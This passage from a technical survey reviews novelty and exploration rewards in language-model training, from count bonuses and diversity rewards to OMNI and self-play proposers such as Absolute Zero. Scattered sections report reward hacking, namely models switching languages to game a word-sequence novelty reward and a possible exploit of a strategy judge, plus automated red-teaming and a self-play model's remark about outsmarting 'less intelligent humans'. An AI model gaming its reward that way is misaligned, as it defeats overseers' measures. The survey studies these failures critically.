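Adding the bonus to GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over five runs, from 80.8% to 82.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 67.1% to 71.3% on Countdown with three or four numbers, and from 38.7% to 47.4% on a harder version that always has four. The gains were larger on the harder tasks, as the researchers had hoped, although scores on the hardest varied by about five points between runs. DAPO without any bonus reached 46.9% on that task, nearly the same as GRPO with it. A 0.5-billion-parameter model stayed close to zero on the easier Countdown game with or without the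 bonus, at 0.3% and 1.1%, so the bonus did little for a model that could barely solve any of the puzzles.

The paper's headline 22% improvement on the 2024 AIME is a relative gain, from 30.0% to 36.7%, or from nine problems to eleven. The model's answers to those problems were no more varied afterwards. With 32 attempts per problem instead of one, GRPO solved one extra problem, and so did GRPO with the bonus. The researchers show that the copying error fell more slowly with the bonus, as evidence of greater diversity in training. But the bonus rewards a high copying error, so this shows that the model earned the reward, not that its reasoning became more varied.

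CDE, MERCI and IMAGINE used different models and tests, so the sizes of their gains don't show which method works best. Yang and colleagues mention benchmarking such methods as future work, and suggest combining several bonuses in one run if they turn out to capture different kinds of novelty.

### Counting in preference training

The tests described so far all have answers that a program can check. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a count bonus to general instruction-following, which is closer to an assistant's work. Its method, COPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more probable without a separate reinforcement-learning stage.

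In the online version of DPO, the model writes new replies between rounds of training, a small scoring model ranks them against existing ones, and the best and worst reply to each prompt become the next pair. If the model always wrote the same reply, each round would add no new information about what people prefer. COPO therefore adds a term to the objective:

$$J_{\text{COPO}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right]$$

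Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the ordinary DPO loss, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are constants, and $N(x,y)$ is the number of times that reply $y$ to prompt $x$ has occurred, as estimated by a coin-flipping network. The network uses one representation of the whole prompt and reply, much like the embeddings that failed in Dai and colleagues' hashing trial, but it learns from the data and does not have to sort replies into fixed buckets.

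The bonus follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means assuming an untested option is as good as the evidence allows. Bai and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is a linear function of fixed features, the total shortfall from the best policy grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. Their experiments ran for three rounds, too few for this guarantee to be very informative about the results.

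COPO was tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's reply to a reference model's, with a correction for length. After three rounds, Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, won 26.9% of comparisons with COPO and 22.2% with online DPO alone. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 35.5% with COPO and 33.2% with online DPO alone. Without the length correction, the Llama model's win rates were closer (32.9% and 32.2%), and another exploration method, SELM, did better than both with 34.8%.

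Between the second and third rounds, the Zephyr model's replies grew about 5% longer and its length-corrected win rate fell from 27.2% to 26.9%. Bai and colleagues suspect the bonus is responsible, since longer replies can be novel just because of their length. The evidence is weak, because after three rounds COPO's replies were only about 1% longer than online DPO's.

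## Rewarding answers that differ from one another

Perplexity and count bonuses compare an answer with the model's own probabilities or its past output. A trainer can also compare several answers to the same prompt and reward those that differ from the others. This requires a rule for deciding when two answers are different, and researchers have tried rules based on wording, meaning, solution strategy and final answer.

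### Open-ended text: wording and prediction error

Red teaming means searching for prompts that make a language model misbehave, so that developers can fix the problem. They can automate the search by training a second model to write such prompts, but a model rewarded only for success tends to repeat a few prompts that work. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) added novelty rewards, which are higher for prompts that resemble the others less. One uses SelfBLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with other texts. Another uses Sentence-BERT, a network that gives sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. The resulting prompts were more varied than those from earlier methods and at least as effective.

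Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took a different approach to training with a reward model, known as RLHF. They returned to the prediction-error reward from video games. At each token the model receives

$$r_t = r_t^{(e)} + \eta\, r_t^{(i)}$$

where $r_t^{(e)}$ comes from the reward model and includes the usual KL penalty, and $\eta$ is a small weight. To compute $r_t^{(i)}$, a small network takes the text so far and the next token, and predicts how a reference language model will represent the extended text. The network's error is the reward. The reward is zero whenever the model picks its most probable token, which leaves about 20% of tokens.

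The group trained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to summarise posts and follow instructions, then sampled ten answers per prompt. They also re-implemented the red-teaming rewards for comparison. The table averages the four models. "Distinct" is the share of one- to five-word sequences that are distinct, and "similarity" is how close the answers are in meaning, measured by Sentence-BERT (maximum 1).

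| Training | Distinct, summaries | Similarity, summaries | Distinct, instructions | Similarity, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| RLHF | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| RLHF, red-teaming rewards | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| RLHF, prediction error | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

On summaries, the prediction-error reward recovered about 30% of the variety in wording that RLHF had removed, but only about 10% of the variety in meaning. On instructions, it recovered about a third of the variety in meaning. The red-teaming rewards, which were designed for a different setting, had little effect.

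Quality stayed about the same or improved. The reward model's scores changed by between −0.03 and +0.16 relative to plain RLHF, while RLHF itself had raised them by 0.34 to 1.45. These scores are not an independent check because the same reward model was used in training, but the average scores GPT-4 gave on MT-Bench, a separate test of conversation, also rose by 0.10 to 0.47. When the group gave the bonus at every token instead of 20% of them, the summaries became no more varied and the reward model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

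### Comparing meanings

DARLING, a method from Meta, uses a trained classifier to label whether two answers mean the same thing (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*). Each answer's diversity score is the share of other answers in its group that the classifier labels as different. The reward is quality multiplied by diversity, so an answer of zero quality gets no reward, however unusual it is.

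Suppose all four rollouts for a mathematics problem are correct, and three use substitution while one uses factoring. Each substitution answer differs from one of the other three, so it gets a reward of 1/3. The factoring answer gets 1. DARLING subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are about −0.17 for the three common answers and +0.5 for the rare one. GRPO would make no update here, because all four answers are correct. DARLING therefore continues to spread probability over several methods after the model has mastered a problem, but it does so by lowering the probability of some correct answers.

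Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. The table shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4o, and the average number of answers with distinct meanings on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Starting model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
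| | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| 70 billion parameters | Starting model | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

This is unusually good evidence for a diversity reward, since quality also rose and one of the models is far larger than those in most exploration research. However, the variety scores are less independent than they look, because the group trained its classifier on the same human judgements used for NoveltyBench's classifier. The gain in quality also depends on the task. On a set of hard prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model won 31.1% of comparisons when trained with DARLING and 33.9% when trained with GRPO, a difference within the margin of error.

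For example, when asked to name a single shop for a leather wallet, without explanation, the larger model originally answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but it also added a paragraph of product details to each suggestion despite the instruction.

Li and colleagues then replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On open-ended text, quality stayed about the same, but the number of distinct meanings fell from 5.49 to 3.59. On competition mathematics, the model learned to earn the reward by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty. Its single-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for plain GRPO and 26.9% for DARLING. Models can exploit a perplexity bonus in similar ways.

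With the classifier, a 4-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points over GRPO in pass@1 and 7.6 points in pass@128, averaged over four competitions. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.9 points in pass@1 and 10.2 points in pass@128.

### Comparing solution strategies

Uniqueness-Aware RL hands a whole group of rollouts to a language model and asks it to sort them by strategy. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, used a larger model from the same family as the one in training, such as Qwen2.5-72B for a 7-billion-parameter model. Their instructions tell this judge to separate solutions only when the overall strategies are completely distinct. For $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$, two solutions by the quadratic formula count as one strategy even if one shows more steps, while factoring counts as another. Each rollout's advantage becomes

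$$A_i' = \frac{A_i}{f_i^{\,\alpha}}$$

where $f_i$ is the number of rollouts in the group with the same strategy as rollout $i$, itself included, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength.

Suppose six of eight rollouts are correct, five using the quadratic formula and one using factoring, and the two wrong rollouts use neither method. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of +0.58, so the formula gets 2.89 in total and factoring gets 0.58. With $\alpha = 1$, each formula rollout keeps one fifth of its advantage, or +0.12, while the factoring rollout keeps its full +0.58, so the two strategies receive the same total. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each formula rollout gets +0.26, and the formula's total is 1.29, still more than twice that of factoring.

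Because the count $f_i$ includes incorrect rollouts, the weighting penalizes failures by an unfamiliar method more than failures by a familiar one. In the earlier invented example, six rollouts used a familiar method and four of them succeeded, while the two that used an unfamiliar method failed. With $\alpha = 1$, each failure by the familiar method gets an advantage of −0.17, and each failure by the unfamiliar one gets −0.5, three times the penalty. The weighting therefore protects rare strategies that already work but does not help a promising one through its early failures. It also has no effect when all eight rollouts are correct.

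The group averaged pass@k over all values of $k$ from 1 to 64. The table gives these averages, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions), olympiad physics, and medical case reports.

| Training | AIME | Humanity's Last Exam | Physics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 13.1 | 11.2 | 21.2 | 55.5 |
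| GRPO | 11.6 | 11.2 | 22.8 | 56.0 |
| Uniqueness-Aware RL | 16.0 | 13.8 | 23.6 | 56.4 |

The lead over GRPO on AIME is between two and three problems out of 60. Hu and colleagues report that pass@1 did not drop, and that the advantage over GRPO is clearest at about 32 or more attempts. With up to 256 attempts, the trained model only tied with the released one on Humanity's Last Exam, at 29.1. On Qwen3-8B, the method also beat DAPO by 1.6 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.4 on physics, and the forking-tokens method by 1.2 and 1.1 points.

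To check whether the extra successes came from new strategies, the researchers collected published solutions to 20 hard AIME problems and counted how many of the known methods appeared among 32 attempts. The trained model covered more methods than the released model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the released model found two. This is direct evidence of more varied strategies, but the comparison didn't include a GRPO model, so some of the gain could come from reinforcement learning in general.

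### What a judge of strategies can get wrong

A judge can mistakenly group different strategies together or separate identical ones. If it grouped factoring with the quadratic formula in the example above, all six correct rollouts would get a sixth of their advantage, and factoring would lose its protection. If it labeled all six as different strategies, every weight would be 1 and the update would be ordinary GRPO. Occasional mistakes of either kind therefore weaken the method but do little damage.

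Consistent mistakes are more dangerous, because the model can learn to exploit them. The judge reads the solution's text, so a model might earn extra credit by announcing a rare method and then doing the standard calculation. Nobody has reported this for Uniqueness-Aware RL, but the model that switched languages to satisfy the four-word count exploited the same kind of gap between a measure and what it is meant to capture. A larger judge is harder to fool than a word count, but it may miss the same things as a smaller model from its own family.

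The judge also doesn't have to check whether the reasoning is valid, and the program that scores the final answer will pass a lucky guess or an argument with two errors that cancel. Such a solution is likely to differ from the others. If the lone "factoring" rollout were a lucky guess, Uniqueness-Aware RL with $\alpha = 1$ would give it half of the group's positive credit, compared with one sixth under GRPO.

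It is also unclear what counts as a strategy outside textbook problems. The judge's instructions for physics include an example that separates energy methods, Newton's second law and the Lagrangian formulation, a distinction most physicists would accept. The instructions for medicine leave the judge to invent a classification for each question, so a rollout could count as rare for its diagnostic reasoning on one case and for its organisation on the next. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the definition depends on the task and that wrong groupings may distort the reward. They also point out that the method measures rarity only within one group of eight, so a solution can count as rare even if the model has produced it many times before.

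Another weakness of DARLING's mathematics classifier is that it was trained on labels from a Llama model, so it reflects that model's standard for which solutions differ. DARLING also compares each correct answer with the incorrect ones, so a correct solution could lose most of its reward if the classifier grouped it with failed attempts that used a similar approach.

### Comparing final answers

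For problems with short, checkable answers, a trainer can compare the answers directly instead of using a judge. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that a model gives fewer than 50 different final answers to a question on average, even over many samples. A program can check whether two of these answers are mathematically equal, so exact counting is possible, whereas hashing whole responses had failed.

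The researchers also found that GRPO can make a model's wrong answers less varied. In their runs, the trained model tried fewer different answers on unsolved questions than the untrained model did with the same number of samples. GRPO skips questions the model never solves, but learning to be certain on the questions it could solve had made it less varied on the others.

One way to reward varied answers is the $1/\sqrt{N}$ bonus from work on games, where $N$ counts how often the model has given an answer to a question. In tests, models trained with this bonus solved more training problems, but their test scores did not consistently improve. This is probably because the correctness of an answer never changes, so the model learns nothing from trying a wrong answer again. A revised version, UCB-Con, subtracts a constant from the bonus. If the constant is 0.5, an answer earns a bonus the first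 three times it appears, nothing the fourth time, and a penalty after that.

The second kind, called Batch, compares the $n$ rollouts in a group:

$$b_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbb{1}\{a_i = a_j\}$$

The sum is the number of other rollouts with the same final answer $a_i$. If five of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 20, the penalties are 0.5, 0.125 and 0 respectively. The trainer multiplies them by 0.1 or 0.2, so they are small next to a typical advantage.

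A model could earn the UCB-Con bonus by giving the same rare answer in all eight rollouts, and the Batch bonus by repeating the same eight different answers in every round. Neither bonus rewards a second method that reaches the same answer, so both encourage variety mainly on problems the model gets wrong. Uniqueness-Aware RL instead encourages different methods on problems the model gets right.

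Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on an easier and a harder set of problems, with three runs per setting. The table shows results in percent, averaged over the four combinations of model and problem set, at each run's best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Method | Pass@1, best | Pass@32, best | Pass@1, end | Pass@32, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.9 | 55.0 | 29.8 | 48.3 |
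| Plain count bonus | 30.7 | 55.2 | 30.1 | 49.4 |
| UCB-Con | 32.5 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 49.4 |
| Batch | 31.8 | 54.9 | 31.5 | 51.0 |

At the best checkpoint, pass@32 was practically the same for every method. It later fell in every run, and the bonuses only slowed the decline. Stopping GRPO early would have preserved pass@32 better than any bonus did. The bonuses raised pass@1 slightly, and the gain lasted to the end of training, most clearly for UCB-Con.

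### Optimising success within several attempts

If the purpose of variety is to solve more problems in several attempts, a trainer could reward that directly and drop the novelty term. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, partly because a novelty term is a second objective whose weight needs careful tuning. Their objective, max@K, is the expected best reward among $K$ attempts, which equals pass@K when rewards are right-or-wrong.

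Such an objective can favour varied answers without measuring how much they differ. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between two equally common types of problem, and algebra solves only one type while geometry solves only the other. With one attempt, any mixture of the two methods succeeds half the time. With two attempts, always using algebra still succeeds half the time, but tossing a coin to choose the method for each attempt succeeds 75% of the time. If the model can already identify which method works, varying the method has no such benefit, because pass@K then rises with the success rate of each attempt.

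The algorithm, MaxPO, scores each set of $K$ rollouts from the same group by the best reward in the set. A rollout's advantage is the average score of all sets that contain it minus the average score of all sets that don't. The table lists these advantages next to GRPO's for groups of eight rollouts with $K = 2$, the value used in the main experiments.

| Correct rollouts | GRPO, correct | GRPO, incorrect | MaxPO, correct | MaxPO, incorrect |
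|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0 | 0 |

When seven of eight rollouts are correct, any two of them include a correct one, so MaxPO makes no update. GRPO gives its strongest penalty to the single failure in that group, which may be the model's only attempt at a different method. MaxPO thus concentrates training on problems the model rarely solves. The model still learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails, and MaxPO treats common and rare correct methods the same. In the example with five formula solutions and one factoring solution, all six would get +0.05.

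Averaged over five mathematics tests, MaxPO's pass@256 was 5.2% higher than that of PKPO, an earlier method with the same objective, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% higher on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. PKPO never gives a negative advantage, which makes its updates noisier. At moderate to large numbers of attempts, MaxPO also beat GRPO and the method that adds entropy to the advantage, but GRPO was competitive at very small numbers.

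Takashiro and colleagues did not compare MaxPO with a method that rewards differences between answers, so the experiments don't settle whether a novelty term is unnecessary. Max@K needs a reliable score for each attempt, which suits mathematics and code, but it does not distinguish a user's tenth near-identical story from a fresh one if both score equally well. DARLING does, as long as its classifier correctly identifies which stories are alike.

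## Letting a language model decide which tasks are interesting

The bonuses described so far change how a model answers a problem the trainer has chosen. The choice of problem also affects exploration, and a learner that could attempt almost anything needs a way to choose what to attempt next. Several groups use a language model to make this choice. In some of their systems, the language model only judges which tasks are interesting, and the learner is a separate game or robot agent. In others, the language model is also the learner and is rewarded for inventing problems of the right difficulty.

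### Why counting and learning progress are not enough

If an agent in a simulated kitchen can practise any task a person could describe, it can rearrange the silverware in endless ways, an example from *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023). Each new arrangement has a visit count of zero, so it earns the full count bonus, however little it differs from the last one.

Rewarding learning progress keeps an agent from getting stuck on a noisy television, but not from endlessly rearranging silverware. There is always another arrangement to learn, and the agent can improve at each one as long as it takes a little practice of its own.

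Zhang and colleagues doubt that a better formula can fix this. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Instead, they leave interestingness undefined and ask a language model which tasks are interesting. People write a great deal about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on that writing should have learned a rough sense of the difference.

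### How OMNI picks a task

OMNI (open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness) starts with learning progress. At regular intervals, the trainer measures the agent's success rate on every task, $t_{\text{eval}}$, and corrects it for luck:

$$t_{\text{norm}} = \frac{t_{\text{eval}} - t_{\text{rand}}}{1 - t_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{rand}}$ is the success rate of an agent that acts at random. If random actions succeed 20% of the time and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the corrected rate is 50%.

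The trainer keeps two running averages of this rate. $p_{\text{recent}}$ moves a tenth of the way toward each new measurement, and $p_{\text{gradual}}$ follows $p_{\text{recent}}$ in the same way, so it lags behind. Learning progress is the gap between them, after a function $f$ has stretched the differences between low success rates:

$$LP = \big|f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\big|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{p + 0.1\,(1-2p)}$$

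If the averages are 20% and 10%, the gap is 0.19. If they are 90% and 80%, it is only 0.015, so the same ten-point difference counts about 13 times as much on a task the agent has barely begun to learn. The trainer turns the gaps into sampling weights that favour the tasks with the largest gaps. Because the formula ignores the sign of the gap, the agent also gets more practice on tasks it is forgetting.

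The next component is the interestingness judge, a language model used without further training. Its prompt lists the tasks the agent already does well, and the judge answers True or False to whether each of the other tasks is interesting. In one set of experiments, the instructions described interesting tasks roughly as those that are novel, diverse, worth learning and different enough from the agent's current skills.

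The trainer labels every task as interesting or boring by repeating one step. It marks the unlabeled task with the highest success rate as interesting, then has the judge pick out which remaining tasks are boring compared with those marked interesting so far. If the agent's best task is "collect wood", the judge should label "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as boring, so the next task marked interesting will be something else.

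Finally, the trainer multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001. Suppose "collect 2 wood" has a weight of 0.6 and "make stone pickaxe" has 0.3. Based on learning progress alone, the trainer would pick the wood task twice as often. If the judge labels the wood task boring, its weight drops to 0.0006, and the agent practises it about once for every 500 attempts at the pickaxe. The judge does not affect the reward, which the agent earns only by completing a task.

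### What the OMNI experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated worlds. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, they labelled 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, which repeat the same tasks with different numbers, and 1,023 tasks designed so that the agent always fails. BabyAI is a small grid of rooms with 1,364 tasks given as instructions such as "go to a red ball". AI2-THOR is a realistic 3D kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks.

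The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and at 60% in AI2-THOR.

| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the agent trained with OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them directly. This is probably because advanced tasks require doing the simple ones several times, so an agent that is learning to craft tools also learns to collect several pieces of wood. In BabyAI, the gains are real but tiny in absolute terms. The average success rate over all tasks was 0.75% with OMNI and 0.59% with learning progress alone.

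Judging was fairly easy in these experiments. In Crafter, GPT-3's prompt contained worked examples, and in one of them "collect 2 wood" became boring once the agent could collect wood. The boring tasks in the experiment were repeats of exactly this kind, so the test mainly shows that GPT-3 could apply a rule illustrated in its prompt. OMNI did almost as well as a version with an ideal judge. It also beat learning progress when the boring tasks were combinations of two tasks or the same task under another name, which is somewhat better evidence of judgement.

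The kitchen experiment allowed an unlimited number of tasks, which could not all be listed in advance, so GPT-4 proposed new ones. It was given the tasks the agent could and could not do, without worked examples, and it suggested three more and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. For an agent that could find an apple, a knife and a potato, it suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. The learning-progress baseline instead drew from randomly generated tasks, some of them long sequences of unrelated steps, and most were too hard. OMNI's lead of 13 tasks to 2 may therefore come more from GPT-4 suggesting tasks the agent could manage than from its ability to judge which tasks are interesting.

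### Worlds written to order

A fixed environment, such as a kitchen or a grid of rooms, limits the tasks a language model can propose. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) partly removes this limit by having a language model write the environments as code for a physics simulator. The learner is a simulated R2D2 robot with six actions, such as moving forward, turning and jumping.

Each round starts from an archive of tasks that the robot has learned or failed. The trainer picks one at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, and asks a language model to describe a new task that is learnable and interesting. A language model then translates the description into a program that builds the world, calculates the reward and determines when an attempt ends. If the program doesn't compile, the model gets the error message and up to five tries to fix it.

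A second interestingness check compares the finished task with the most similar tasks in the archive, because the model that proposed it was given only part of the archive. Tasks that pass go to a reinforcement-learning agent, which starts from the skills it learned on the most similar successful task. Separate generated code checks whether the agent has succeeded. After a failure, the language model can modify the task, for example by simplifying the world. After several failures, the task enters the archive as one the agent couldn't learn.

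In one run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the second check rejected one. The robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the system proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned that too. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks. The longest run had 200 rounds but no training, because Faldor and colleagues assumed that the robot would learn every task. That run shows how varied the proposed tasks were, but not whether a robot could have learned them.

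They also ran one version of the system without the archive and another without any request for interesting tasks. Both produced less diverse tasks than the full system. They report the difference as statistically significant, but with three runs per version, their test can at best just reach the usual 5% threshold. A second measure counts the tasks that the robot learned and that a language model rated interesting given the earlier ones. The full system did best here too, but this is partly circular because it already used a language model's opinion to choose its tasks.

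The success check is another weak point. When 50 people judged the robot's attempts, their judgements matched the generated code's 72.7% of the time. When the code wrongly reports a success, the archive records a skill that the robot doesn't have, and later tasks build on it. Faldor and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each task and did not test whether any of them could do the others' tasks, so the experiments don't show that training on varied tasks makes a single agent more capable.

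### When the opinion becomes the reward

In OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, the agent wastes practice time when the language model misjudges which tasks are interesting. Other systems use the model's judgement as the reward, which gives the agent a reason to exploit the model's mistakes.

ELLM, which Du and colleagues published in 2023, gives a language model a written description of the agent's situation and asks it for sensible goals. The agent earns a reward when a description of what it has just done is close in meaning to one of those goals. According to Zhang and colleagues, the main difference between ELLM and OMNI is that OMNI uses the agent's past successes to decide what to suggest next.

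In Motif, a method for the dungeon game NetHack, a language model compares pairs of short text messages from the game and picks the one that describes the more promising event. It doesn't propose goals. Motif fits a small reward model to thousands of these choices and uses its scores to reward the agent as it plays. The language model doesn't see the screen, so an event that produces no message can't affect its choices.

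SENSEI applies the same idea to images from video games and simulated robots. A model that can process images picks the more interesting of two images, and a reward model learns to reproduce its choices. The agent also gets a bonus for reaching situations it can't yet predict, so it first heads for places that look interesting and then explores from there.

A reward model learned from opinions takes much less compute than asking a large model about every step, but it stays fixed while the learner trains against it. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a learner optimises against it. They suggest correcting the model from time to time with new human ratings, much as developers use human preferences to train assistants.

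### Training a model to set its own problems

All the learners so far are small agents, and the language models that advise them never change. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model itself, without any problems written by people. In one of its two roles, as the proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input for it. Running the program gives the output, so every problem comes with a verified answer.

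As the solver, the same model then works on three kinds of problem. It predicts the output from the program and the input, finds an input that would produce a given output, or reconstructs the program from examples. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, while the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate over $n$ attempts, the proposer receives

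$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, and one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125. A problem that it never solves earns nothing, so a proposer that aims for extreme difficulty takes a risk. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$, the proposer's expected reward is

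$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, the formula is highest at a success rate of about 26%, where it equals 0.65. It equals 0.50 at a success rate of 50% and 0.29 at 5%. It therefore favours harder problems than those with a 50% success rate, where GRPO's updates are strongest.

Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as maximising the model's learning progress, but the formula measures difficulty at a single moment. If the solver's success rate on one kind of problem stayed at 26% for the whole run, those problems would keep earning the top reward, whereas under OMNI's measure they would soon earn none.

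The system also rejects random programs. It runs each program twice and discards it if the results differ, because an unpredictable output would be hard to grade. This also blocks the obvious version of the noisy television problem, a program that flips coins and could otherwise keep earning the proposer a reward. The check is rough, since a program that flips one coin gives the same result twice half the time, but the prompt also forbids random functions.

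Absolute Zero does well for a method that uses no human-written problems. It raised the average of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's coding and mathematics scores from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best competing method, trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 48.6%, but it started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero reached only 46.8% from there, so part of its lead comes from a better starting model. On Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero scored 19.2%, against 20.5% for a method with human-selected problems.

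The proposer's reward also accounts for little of the gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but guided the proposer only by its prompt, the average was 45.4%, a loss of 1.4 points. The prompt normally shows the proposer some of its earlier problems and asks for something different. Without those examples, the average was 43.8%, a loss of 3.0 points. In this experiment, on one 7-billion-parameter model, asking for novelty in the prompt helped more than training the proposer to write problems of the right difficulty.

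### What the proposer learned to write

A reward for difficulty doesn't distinguish a deep problem from a confusing one. Zhao and colleagues compared programs that do the same thing and found that the proposer's versions were on average slightly more complicated than the solver's. They note that the proposer often made its code more convoluted.

Zhao and colleagues also report several instances of worrying reasoning from the Llama model. At step 132 of training, the model, acting as proposer, planned a "ludicrous and convoluted" function and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that self-improving systems of this kind still need oversight.

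The prompt accounts for much of the passage. It specifies a problem that requires deep reasoning, describes it as an I.Q. test for a "test subject", and lists difficulty among the criteria. Given these instructions and a reward for defeating the solver, it is unsurprising that the model writes about outsmarting someone. But the contempt for humans was not part of the prompt. To find out whether training produced it, one would have to compare the trained and untrained models on the same prompt.

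### R-Zero and its successors

R-Zero, also from 2025, splits the roles between two models, a challenger and a solver. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) restates the challenger's reward as

$$r = 1 - 2\,\Big|\,p - \tfrac12\,\Big|$$

where $p$ is the probability of the solver's most common answer. If five of ten attempts agree on one answer and the rest are scattered, the reward is 1. If eight agree it is 0.4, and if all ten agree it is zero. The reward needs no answer key, so it can work outside programming, but it has no equivalent of Python's verdict either. A vaguely worded question can earn the full reward by splitting the solver's answers between two readings.

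*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* criticises the formula on similar grounds. It trains models to use tools on images, and argues that the solver's uncertainty shows how confused it is, not whether a question calls for a tool or would teach the solver to use one. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) keeps the challenger but rewards it when several different solvers disagree, to produce harder questions. This resembles the multi-head bonus in CDE, which also uses disagreement between learners as a sign that there is more to learn.

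Most of the other successors apply the method to new kinds of tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and its proposer adjusts its questions based on the solver's feedback. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a coder that draws the pictures for visual questions, and *LongZero* (2026) works on reasoning over long documents. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver, and *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer.

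The rewards in Absolute Zero, R-Zero and *Beyond Uncertainty* all measure difficulty or disagreement, not whether a problem is worth solving, so the silverware objection applies to them too. A proposer could keep writing programs with slightly different loops as long as they stayed at the right difficulty for the solver. In Absolute Zero, only the prompt's request for something different discourages this.

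### Do models and people find the same problems interesting?

OMNI relies on the assumption that language models and people find similar tasks interesting. Mishra, Machino and colleagues tested this for mathematics in *A Matter of Interest* (2025). They recruited 63 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and used 18 problems, most of them taken or adapted from American school competitions. Each person spent at least a minute on each of ten problems before rating how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. Twelve language models from five families rated the same problems 20 times each.

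The researchers compared average ratings using $R^2$, the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other set accounts for. The $R^2$ between a model and the human participants ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. When the researchers randomly split the people into two halves, the $R^2$ between the halves was 0.72, so the best models matched the average human ratings about as well as other people did. These models came from the French company Mistral and were mostly poor at matching human ratings of difficulty. DeepSeek's and Qwen's reasoning models were poor at matching human ratings of both interestingness and difficulty.

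These figures come from only 18 problems, and one of them is "What is 28 + 13?", which the researchers included to catch careless participants. Almost any judge would rate it near the bottom, and one extreme item can raise $R^2$ noticeably in a set this small.

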